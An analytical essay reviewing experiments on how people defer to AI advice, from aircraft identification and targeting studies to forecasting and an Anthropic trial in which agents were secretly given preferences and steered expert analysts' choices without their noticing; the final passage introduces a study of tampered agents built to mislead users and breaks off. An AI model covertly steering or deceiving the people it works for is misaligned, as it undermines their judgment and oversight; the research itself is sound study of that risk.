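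Both conclusions may be flawed because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The paper states that it covers rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of rounds. That gives about 519 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 in the analysis. Contradictions alone should have numbered about half that. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580 rounds, close to the reported 1,592.

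The researchers therefore apparently counted people who were right from the start as having rejected correct advice. A cadet who says "enemy", hears the AI agree and keeps that answer has not rejected anything, but would be counted in the 44.4%.

The effect on the figures could be large. Suppose the AI's advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice. The advice would then have confirmed a correct answer about 199 times and corrected a wrong one about 59 times. Of the 229 supposed rejections, about 199 would have been confirmations, and only about 30 would have been corrections that a cadet ignored. Under the same assumptions, but with their practice score of 52%, members of the public would have ignored about 304 of 382 corrections.

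These numbers are rough because participants had no time limit in practice, and because small changes in the assumed accuracy of their first answers would change the results considerably. But they show that the groups could have differed greatly in how willing they were to accept a correction, despite nearly identical percentages of 44.4% and 45.1%. The published figures can't establish that the cadets were averse to algorithms, or that they were as averse as the public.

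### What made the cadets different?

The cadets were much better at the task, which may partly explain their resistance to wrong advice. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from almost any adviser with some skill, while a cadet who gets 77% right has more reason to stick with their own answer. The public might therefore have followed wrong advice more often because they had weaker evidence of their own, rather than because they were worse at judging AI.

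Kahn and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. This suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of its effect. None of the other characteristics had a statistically significant effect, including AI background, which had seemed important in the nine-country survey.

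The surveys were also three years apart. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by May 2025 many people had used a chatbot and seen one make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first argument shows that the task was equally hard in both years, but people's willingness to follow an AI could still have changed. Separating the effect of being a cadet from the effect of answering in 2025 would require a new survey of the public.

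The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's description than comparable members of the public did. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered to the cadets. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the difference, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the exact levels.

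The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets' attention to testing couldn't have helped them tell right advice from wrong, as it might have if the description had been accurate. It showed only that they used the information they had about reliability. The cadets also expressed more balanced views about AI than the public did, with more enthusiasm about its benefits but also more worry about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public agreed.

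West Point teaches cadets about AI and its limits, which Kahn and colleagues think may explain the results, though they say they can't prove it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz, who worked on both aircraft studies, says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An experiment could test whether the training works by giving it to a random half of a class. Comparing cadets with the public doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of how West Point selects its students.

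### Why people followed the robot more often

The drone and aircraft experiments can be compared by the share of all trials in which people switched to wrong advice. When the robot in the drone experiment disagreed with students, they reversed 58% of their identifications and their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, so they went from right to wrong in about 38% of disagreements and from wrong to right in about 20%. Since the robot disagreed in half of the trials, students switched to wrong advice in about 19% of all trials. The equivalent figures for the easier aircraft rounds are 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets, so the students' rate was about twice the public's and five times the cadets'. The 58% figure is not comparable with the aircraft figures because it covers only disagreements and includes switches to the right answer.

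The most plausible reason for the remaining difference is that participants in the aircraft task could check the advice by comparing the wings and tail on the screen with a guide. Participants in the drone task had only their memory of a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second, so looking at the photograph again couldn't tell them whether the robot was right. The nine-country survey offers some support for this explanation within a single experiment, because people changed their answers more often when the aircraft were harder to identify. But they also had less time in some of these rounds, so visibility may not fully explain the effect.

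An Australian experiment fits this explanation. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each. The cadets controlled a remote gun that protected a patrol, and could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. In a clip, a stranger might approach with a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, some of which were wrong.

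The labels had no detectable effect on whether the cadets shot. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to ignore the labels. This is plausible, because a cadet who can see a camera in someone's hand has little use for a label, right or wrong. But with 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The labels also only named objects and did not recommend shooting.

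Visibility can't explain everything. The public could see the evidence on the screen in the aircraft task, but they still found it very hard and were right only 52% of the time in practice. Their evidence was no better than that of the drone students, who were right 72% of the time, yet the public followed wrong advice less often. Perhaps having something to look at made them overconfident. They may also have put less effort into a survey than the students put into a session with a talking robot, and keeping the first answer is the easiest way to finish a round.

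The way the robot delivered its advice had little effect on how often people changed their minds. In an online experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared the humanoid, which gestured, made facial expressions and thanked people for changing their minds, with a box-like machine that talked and one that gave its advice only in a text box. People reversed their identifications in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of disagreements, respectively. But even the text-box version had explained the task aloud beforehand, and participants worked with the same robot throughout. In the aircraft task, the adviser was a line of text that could change from an AI to a human analyst, or from well tested to untested, in the next round. People may have been more willing to follow a partner they had met than an adviser that could change each round, but neither experiment tested that.

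Speed probably mattered mainly because it left people with weaker evidence. Aircraft participants had seven or ten seconds to study a single image. Drone participants saw each photograph for well under a second but could take as long as they wanted to decide. The drone experiment therefore doesn't show that people defer to AI because they have to decide quickly, which is the usual concern about AI in real targeting.

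The type of participant may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias mostly in studies of people without relevant knowledge or a stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their own work found weaker evidence of it, or none. The Australian and West Point cadets fit this pattern reasonably well, though they were students, not experienced officers. In the drone experiments, the online participants reversed more often than the students, but they were also less accurate to begin with.

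### When the cost of a strike rises

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest experimental study with military participants. It used a replica of a real AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

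This result is hard to compare directly with the others because willingness to approve a strike shows which source people prefer, but not whether they approved too many strikes or too few. Someone could prefer a human source and still accept far too many of an AI's recommendations. According to *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also led people to evaluate the AI's advice more thoughtfully. But a smaller gap in approval between human and AI sources would be an improvement only if the AI's recommendations were good enough to justify the extra approvals.

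The Israeli result and the drone participants' reluctance to change "ally" to "enemy" both support the idea that people want more evidence before they accept AI advice to kill. The Israeli result also suggests that showing people the reasons for a recommendation can make them more willing to accept it. In the aircraft and video tasks, however, visible evidence seems to have helped people resist the adviser. These findings are compatible because evidence about the target lets people check a recommendation, which the evidence may support or contradict.

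The analyst watching the convoy has both kinds of evidence. The trucks are on the screen, so the analyst can count them and look for weapons. But the agent may have based the label "hostile" on hours of radio traffic that the analyst never heard. The analyst then has little more than an impression to weigh against the label, like the drone participants trying to remember a symbol. If people mainly resist advice they can check for themselves, the analyst may correct the agent on the number of vehicles, which it counts very well, and defer to it on the passengers' intentions, which it judges poorly.

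## How do intelligence and national security professionals respond to AI advice?

Counting vehicles is the part of the convoy job where the analyst can most easily check the agent. One of the few experiments on intelligence analysts used a very similar task. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports two experiments with US intelligence staff and two with online workers. Hood works at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, and did the research as a fellow at National Intelligence University.

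### Imagery analysts counting cars

Hood recruited 75 analysts with a background in imagery. The 47 who finished had about eight years' experience on average. They counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, which also showed similar-looking two-door cars and hatchbacks. Two analysts had counted the cars beforehand and settled their differences by discussion, and their count served as the ground truth. Participants earned nothing for taking part or for accuracy.

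The analysts were told that an AI agent had also counted the cars, using six algorithms, but there was no AI, and the recommended count was a random number from a range centred on the correct answer. Half of the analysts saw only the recommended count. The other half saw a table of statistics for all six algorithms and learned to pick the one that fitted its data best, a format that Hood calls more explainable.

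| | Single count | Table of six models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in cars | 6.06 | 3.94 | 0.03 |
| Average distance from the AI's count | 6.01 | 5.01 | 0.26 |
| Self-rated reliance on the AI, out of 7 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 0.06 |

The analysts who saw the table made about a third fewer errors. Their final answers were not significantly closer to the AI's count, so Hood suggests that the detailed format improved their thinking rather than making them follow the AI more.

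The table explained very little, however. It didn't show which cars the AI had counted, so nobody could use it to find a mistake. It did show how much the models disagreed. In the sample that participants saw during training, the six counts ranged from 4 to 26, which would give an analyst reason to count the cars carefully. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about the value of showing uncertainty than about the value of explanations.

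The measure of reliance, which is how close an analyst's count is to the AI's, is also flawed. Suppose an image contains 20 sedans and the AI's random count is equally likely to be 16 or 24. An analyst who ignores the AI and correctly counts 20 will be 4 away from the AI's count in either case. An analyst who ignores it and counts 30 will be 14 or 6 away, or 10 on average. The first analyst appears to rely on the AI more, although neither used it. A two-stage design would have avoided this problem, and a group with no AI would have shown whether the advice helped.

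The monograph is best known for claiming that professionals did better with more explainable advice but disliked that advice. Its reporting of the dislike is inconsistent. In the statistical analysis, analysts who saw the table disliked the AI less, but according to the discussion and conclusion, they disliked it more.

### Letting people choose the format

The second experiment tested whether people do better when they can choose how much detail they see. Hood recruited 124 current and former NGA business analysts and editors, with about 15 years' experience on average, to count the spelling and grammar mistakes in four passages. All of them learned about both formats. Half then chose one, and Hood assigned the rest to one at random. About two-thirds of those given a choice picked the single count.

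| Average error | Format assigned | Format chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Single count | 4.83 | 3.35 |
| Table of six models | 3.04 | 3.46 |

Hood concludes that having a choice made people more accurate whichever format they chose, but these figures support that only for the single count. People who chose the table were slightly less accurate than people who had to use it.

Choice had its largest effect on whether people finished. Of the 62 participants who could choose a format, 55 completed the task, compared with 28 of the 62 who couldn't. That is a big difference for a small change to the software, and Hood reads it as greater engagement. But the dropouts also weaken the comparison of errors, because only 14 people remained in each of the assigned groups, and they may have differed from the 34 who gave up. Among participants with a choice, those who picked the table may already have been more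 comfortable with statistics.

Participants who could choose said they had relied on the AI more (4.12 out of 7, versus 3.08), but their answers were no closer to the AI's counts. It is unclear how the format itself affected self-rated reliance, because two of the monograph's tables show opposite effects.

### People who only feel like experts

In the experiments with online workers, participants played film executives who looked at a fake poster and decided whether to make the film. An AI agent called Artemis gave a recommendation each time. Participants earned $2, plus five cents for each decision that matched what most earlier participants had chosen and minus five cents for each that didn't. Hood intended the task to resemble an analyst deciding whether to accept an intelligence product that an AI has recommended.

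Before they started, participants read tips about film posters and took a test. Half of them got tips that helped with the test, and the others got tips that didn't. The first group rated their own expertise at about 5 out of 7, while the second rated theirs below 2. Hood wrote the tips so that they wouldn't help anyone judge a particular poster, so the groups differed in how expert they felt but not in how much they knew.

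During practice, Artemis expressed its advice either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"). For half of the participants, it then switched to the other format for the real decisions. The switch simulated the experience of operations centre staff, who often move between computers with different settings. The monograph's summary describes the advice as looking different each time, but the format changed only once.

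| Average number of recommendations accepted, apparently out of 6 | Same format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (103 people), felt expert | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| First experiment, felt non-expert | 3.79 | 4.91 |
| Second experiment (157 people), felt expert | 4.41 | 4.21 |
| Second experiment, felt non-expert | 3.85 | 4.52 |

In both experiments, people who felt like non-experts accepted more advice after the format changed, and people who felt like experts hardly reacted. Hood had expected the change to look like a malfunction and discourage people from taking the advice. The proposed explanation is that unsure people noticed and relied on the advice more when it looked unfamiliar, but neither experiment tested this.

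The evidence for the effect is weak. In the first experiment, Artemis always recommended making the film, so anyone inclined to say yes would have appeared to follow its advice, and the difference between the two groups' reactions was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). In the second, Artemis sometimes advised against the film, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.046). In that experiment, non-experts who saw a changed format accepted about as much advice as experts who saw a consistent one. Posters also have no correct answer beyond popularity, and Hood didn't report whether people who accepted more advice earned more money. Standardising the settings on analysts' computers, as the monograph recommends, would be cheap and sensible, but these results give managers little reason to rearrange shifts according to who feels like an expert.

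### National security professionals as forecasters

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for one business event and two geopolitical events, then saw advice and answered again. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a person. More accurate forecasts earned more entries in a prize draw. The prize was $10 for the online workers and an iPad for the professionals.

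The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a person, and less than the 30% typical in such research. Because they discounted human advice just as heavily, the result does not show a particular dislike of algorithms, though people often cite it as evidence that experts are averse to them.

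Their stubbornness seems to have cost them some accuracy. When participants believed that the advice came from a person, the two groups forecast about equally well. When they believed that it came from an algorithm, the online workers did better. Logg's team measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. For a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.5. The advice itself had very uneven scores:

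| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will Britain formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

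The advice scored 0.68 on average, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If the sanctions had come three days later, it would have scored 0.03 on that question and 0.18 on average. With only three events, how much anyone could gain by following the advice depended heavily on luck. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals discounted advice, but much weaker evidence of how much that habit would reduce their accuracy over a year of forecasts.

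Calling the national security professionals experts is also questionable. On a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they rated how often they made forecasts at work as 3.73 on average. They were no more accurate than the online workers when both groups believed they had human advice, so they had no obvious advantage in skill that would justify giving the adviser so little weight.

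### Forecasters with statistical models

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested machine advice on a much larger scale in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ended in May 2020. IARPA reports that the programme increased accuracy by 10% over human forecasts alone. Most of the forecasters did not work in intelligence, but they answered the kinds of questions that analysts face, about conflicts, elections, disease and prices.

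*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems. The results cover eight months of the competition, in which 1,085 people made forecasts on 398 questions, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. The researchers randomly assigned SAGE's own 547 participants to three versions of the system. The first showed a chart of past data when one was available. The second added a statistical model's forecast based on that data, and the third also let people adjust the model. The model's forecasts were available for 177 of the questions.

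Skilled forecasters who could see the model's forecasts did better than those who saw only past data. SAGE as a whole also beat a human-only baseline, partly because it combined the human and machine forecasts mathematically, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. This meant it could benefit from the model even when people ignored its forecasts.

Forecasters mostly ignored a model's advice in a 2020 study by Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, which compared people who saw the model's forecasts with people who saw only the charts. On average, forecasters gave 86% of the weight to their own view and 14% to the model's forecast. For example, a group that would have forecast 40% without help would have moved to about 44% after seeing a model forecast of 70%.

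This looks like severe underreliance, but Abeliuk and colleagues don't conclude that people should simply have trusted the model more. The model was about as good as the forecasters overall, better on some questions and worse on others. In simulations, raising everyone's trust improved forecasts where the model was good and worsened them at least as much where it was poor. The model also used the kind of data that everyone could see in the charts, so its forecasts often added little for someone who had studied the charts.

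The average weight is an estimate for the group, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the model's advice. It doesn't show whether people who stayed close to their own view distrusted the model or were confident in themselves.

These statistical models are now old technology. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses 1,055 of the competition's forecasts alongside data from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of people and language models on geopolitical questions. However, it tests a strategy for combining human and AI judgments rather than how a forecaster reacts to a language model's advice. Unlike the competition's models and the fake agent in the car-counting task, a language model can also argue for its forecast in fluent prose.

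### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports what officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges said about AI in a survey, whereas all of those experiments recorded what people did with advice. In October 2023, Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful adversary. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from officers like them.

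The survey was a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers vary many features of a scenario at random to work out how much each one matters. Each officer rated nine scenarios, which differed in features such as the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, and who regulated it. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers' average ratings were:

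| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Used for intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers cared most about civilian deaths. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made little difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." When Lushenko repeated a scenario to check consistency, the officers gave the same answer 87% of the time.

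Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically, but officers' stated trust can't show whether they defer in practice. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit had sensible doubts about their automated aid too, yet they obeyed most of its wrong instructions. The survey also told officers how precise each system was and how many people it had killed, whereas a commander who receives a recommendation to strike may know neither.

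Lushenko presents the answers as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers rated a technology that forces might use for strikes, intelligence collection or relaying communications, not an adviser. An officer could strongly trust an AI to relay messages and still reject its advice about going to war. The Israeli targeting experiments came closer to testing whether people act on an AI's recommendation, because they asked military personnel whether they would approve a strike based on information from an AI, though the strikes were hypothetical.

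### Does expertise protect people from bad advice?

Agencies that put a human in charge of an AI's recommendations often assume that an experienced professional will catch its mistakes. "Experience" can refer to skill at the task, knowledge of AI or confidence, and these have different effects.

The forecasting competition offers the best test of how skill affects people's use of advice. Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill on 126 other questions that had no model forecast, so people couldn't appear skilled by copying the model. The more skilled half of forecasters gave the model about 15% of the weight, compared with 7% for the rest. They were also better at giving it more weight on questions where it outperformed most people, and less inclined to follow it just because it agreed with them.

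Skill seems to have helped the West Point cadets too, who identified aircraft much better than the public and followed wrong advice less often. But even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment became far less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. This is weaker evidence than Dratsch's experiment because six readers is a small group and, if the researchers chose them for their unusually good unaided scores on the same cases, some decline was likely by chance.

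One difference is that the forecasters could see the model's record build up over eight months, whereas the radiologists had only 40 mammograms. The forecasters tended to trust the model less after it had done poorly. Skilled people don't necessarily know where a particular AI goes wrong, so an analyst with 20 years' experience of imagery may know no better than a newcomer which of a new agent's labels to doubt.

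Knowledge of AI is a less reliable protection. In Logg's experiment, people who said they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from both humans and algorithms. This shows a general reluctance to take advice, not an ability to spot an algorithm's errors. Requarth describes a 2025 study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law-school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. In the nine-country aircraft survey, however, among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of advice. None of these studies randomly assigned participants to learn about AI, so the differences could come from education, age or a habit of claiming to know things.

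The film-poster experiments isolated the effect of confidence by making randomly chosen participants feel like experts. In the second experiment, those participants accepted about as many recommendations overall as the others (p = 0.54). A short test can't reproduce the confidence of a long career, but feeling like an expert did not by itself make people resist the AI. Logg's professionals may have discounted advice for some other reason, such as a working culture in which analysts have to defend their own judgments.

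A long career may also make it harder for people to notice what has influenced them. Requarth recounts an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed the valuations of experienced estate agents as much as those of students. The students tended to admit this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had gone by the property itself. An intelligence agency that asks its senior analysts whether an AI is affecting their judgment could likewise get sincere but wrong answers.

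Requarth also points out that a person can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up thinking about different questions. In a 2026 experiment, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty, and most of them didn't notice. Warning them beforehand made no difference. An analyst who deletes "probably hostile" from an agent's draft may still spend the remaining minutes searching the video for weapons, and never ask whether the trucks have come from an olive press. Experiments that record only a count or a probability can't detect this influence.

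## What happens when the agent does the analysis as well as advising?

An agent that only labels the convoy leaves the analyst free to watch the video and form an opinion first. But agents now also gather evidence, analyse it and write up the options, so the analyst may see the evidence only after the agent has selected and arranged it. The agent may have searched six hours of radio traffic rather than six days, translated only the calls that mentioned the road, and counted any long object in a truck as a possible weapon. Each choice may be reasonable, but an analyst who reads "probably hostile" may not realise the agent made any of them. The analyst can still reject the label, but no longer has an independent first answer to compare it with.

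Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and agents divided the work in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programming and data analysis. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction. A language model classified the decisions from transcripts, so it may have attributed to people some choices that the agent had persuaded them to make. The distinction between "what" and "how" is also unclear in data analysis, because choosing how to measure a programme's success can take one line of code and still change the conclusion.

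### The farming cooperative

Professionals who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. The participants were 50 practitioners of *causal inference*, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a programme or treatment.

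Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Farms had chosen for themselves whether to enrol. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. Participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour and faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

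| Decision | Options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Advice can increase a harvest and also make it more expensive |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for recorded differences between farms, or compare how much each group changed over time | Enrolled farms may have been better run from the start |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled | Volunteers may benefit more than other farms would |
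| How to weight farms | By production, or equally | Weighting by production gives large farms more influence |
| What to recommend | Extend the service, or end it | This is the board's decision |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, reports that the agent was not to falsify data and was to change its recommendation if the data clearly contradicted it. One participant's agent might recommend yield per hectare because farmers understand it, while another's might recommend yield per unit of cost because a bigger harvest is no improvement if it costs too much to grow. Both arguments are sound, and no participant guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance.

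### Measuring deference without a right answer

The researchers compared the choices of people whose agent favoured an option with those of people whose agent favoured the alternative. They couldn't count how often people followed wrong advice, because both options were defensible. The coin flips made the two groups alike except for chance differences, so a large difference in their choices had to come from the agent. The first two rows below are invented, and the third shows what the trial's average result would look like if both options were equally popular.

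| | Choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it | Choose it when the agent favours the alternative | Effect of the agent | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ignores the agent, and 70% prefer yield per hectare | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50% |
| Everyone follows the agent | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |
| The trial's average | 86% | 14% | 72 points | 86% |

A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so people who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time, even if nearly all of them preferred the same option. Across the four analytical decisions in the trial, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Assuming nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the 72-point effect means that the coin flip determined about 72% of these choices. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option whatever the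 agent favoured, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's recommendation.

Without random assignment, 86% agreement would reveal very little about the agent's influence, since the analyst and the agent might have learned the same methods from the same textbooks. Researchers could use this design for intelligence questions that may never have an answer, such as whether a foreign leader is bluffing. They would give half of the analysts an agent that leaned towards "bluffing" and the other half an agent that leaned towards "serious", then compare their assessments. The difference would measure how much the agent influenced the analysts, but judging whether that influence was warranted would still require a standard for good decisions.

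### How the analysis shaped the recommendation

The agent's preference had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. People were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). This estimate is less precise because each participant made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical choices. The agent's preference also seemed to make people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.110).

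However, by the time participants reached the recommendation, their earlier choices had already strongly influenced it. Suppose the service increases yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%, and only the first figure clears the board's threshold. The agent can then change the recommendation by influencing which measure the analyst accepts, without ever arguing for or against the service.

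Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation using only the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The difference is about ten people, and the analysis was exploratory rather than preregistered. The pattern is plausible because the recommendation depends on the estimate, but a larger trial could find a weaker link.

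### How much did the analysts decide for themselves?

According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many probably had no opinion for the agent to change, which may be why they followed it so much more than people in earlier experiments followed advisers. The forecasters in Abeliuk's study, who gave a statistical model only 14% of the weight, could study the charts and reach their own view, and the model didn't do any of their work.

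When the agent contradicted a position that a participant had already taken, the participant switched 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that contradiction raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points compared with agreement. But if the agent spoke first in 77% of about 200 decisions, participants spoke first in at most 46, and the agent would have opposed them in about half of those. The 60% therefore probably rests on only about two dozen cases. Switching was also easy because the other option was defensible too. People have less reason to resist being told that yield per cost is a better measure than being told that a camera they can see is a rifle.

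Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Repeating the agent's argument doesn't prove deference, since an analyst who would have chosen yield per hectare anyway might give the same standard reason. People who have to justify a method usually explain why it's good, not who suggested it, so leaving out the agent isn't necessarily a sign of self-deception. The researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a board that read these justifications would have had little idea of the agent's influence. A commander who asks why an analyst considers a convoy hostile could be just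 as unaware that an agent influenced the answer.

The low stakes may have increased the agent's influence. The cooperative didn't exist, so a bad recommendation wouldn't deprive any farm of a useful service. An analyst whose name will appear on an assessment that sends soldiers down a road has more reason to question the agent's choices, though perhaps less time. Participants also knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. An expert on a region's militias might have firmer views about which radio calls matter. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences between groups.

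The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering test after seeing the results. Late registration weakens that protection, but it is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points. It would matter more for borderline results such as the 17-point effect, which the researchers reported as not significant.

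### Is it a mistake to accept a defensible option?

Nobody in the trial had to accept a bad method, and the agent seems to have improved their work in other ways. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. The trial gave all 50 participants the agent and randomized only its preferences, so the comparison with people who worked without it isn't randomized. If those people were less skilled or less motivated, that could explain part of the gap. Even so, the difference is large, and it concerns work in which some choices are clearly mistakes. A manager who removed the agent to protect the analysts' independence could get many more faulty analyses.

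An analyst with no preference between two methods also loses nothing by using the one the agent chose. But some of the choices in the trial depended on what the cooperative valued. A board that wants bigger harvests would use yield per hectare, while one that wants cheaper harvests would use yield per unit of cost. If the agent picks the measure and the analyst doesn't mention it, the board never gets to decide. The analyst is then wrong to present a conclusion as what the data show when a different reasonable choice would have reversed it.

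Accepting the agent's choices also creates a problem that no single analyst can see. The coin flips gave different participants agents with different preferences, but an ordinary agent tends to have the same ones each time. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If several teams use this agent and mostly follow it, they will tend to reach the same conclusion. A decision-maker could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation, when the teams together would provide little more evidence than one team alone, even though each might have made a defensible choice.

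The conclusions an agent tends to favour can also depend on how someone describes the question. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers that they were told were about different subjects. The researchers had first measured what the agents' models believed about each subject. The agents reached positive conclusions most often when those conclusions matched the model's beliefs, and least often when they contradicted them. If agents that analyse intelligence behave similarly, the same pattern of vehicle movements could look more threatening when the agent is told that the trucks belong to a group it already considers violent. That may be sensible if the belief is well founded, but the analyst needs to know that the conclusion isn't based on the movements alone.

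Telling the agent what to believe may not restore the variety that different analysts would have provided. Human researchers who study whether immigration reduces support for social policy reach different results partly because they have different views on the subject. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief before they analysed data on this question. The agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some of their methods, but not in the way that people with those views had. This steadiness is an advantage if the concern is that agents flatter their users, but it also means that analysts with different opinions could all get much the same analysis.

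### When the agent is not honest

The agent in the farming trial argued honestly, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied what people do when someone has tampered with an agent to mislead them. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), in which 303 people used agents for nine kinds of task, including choosing a job candidate and working with software. They didn't present the study as a security test, because that would have put participants on their guard.

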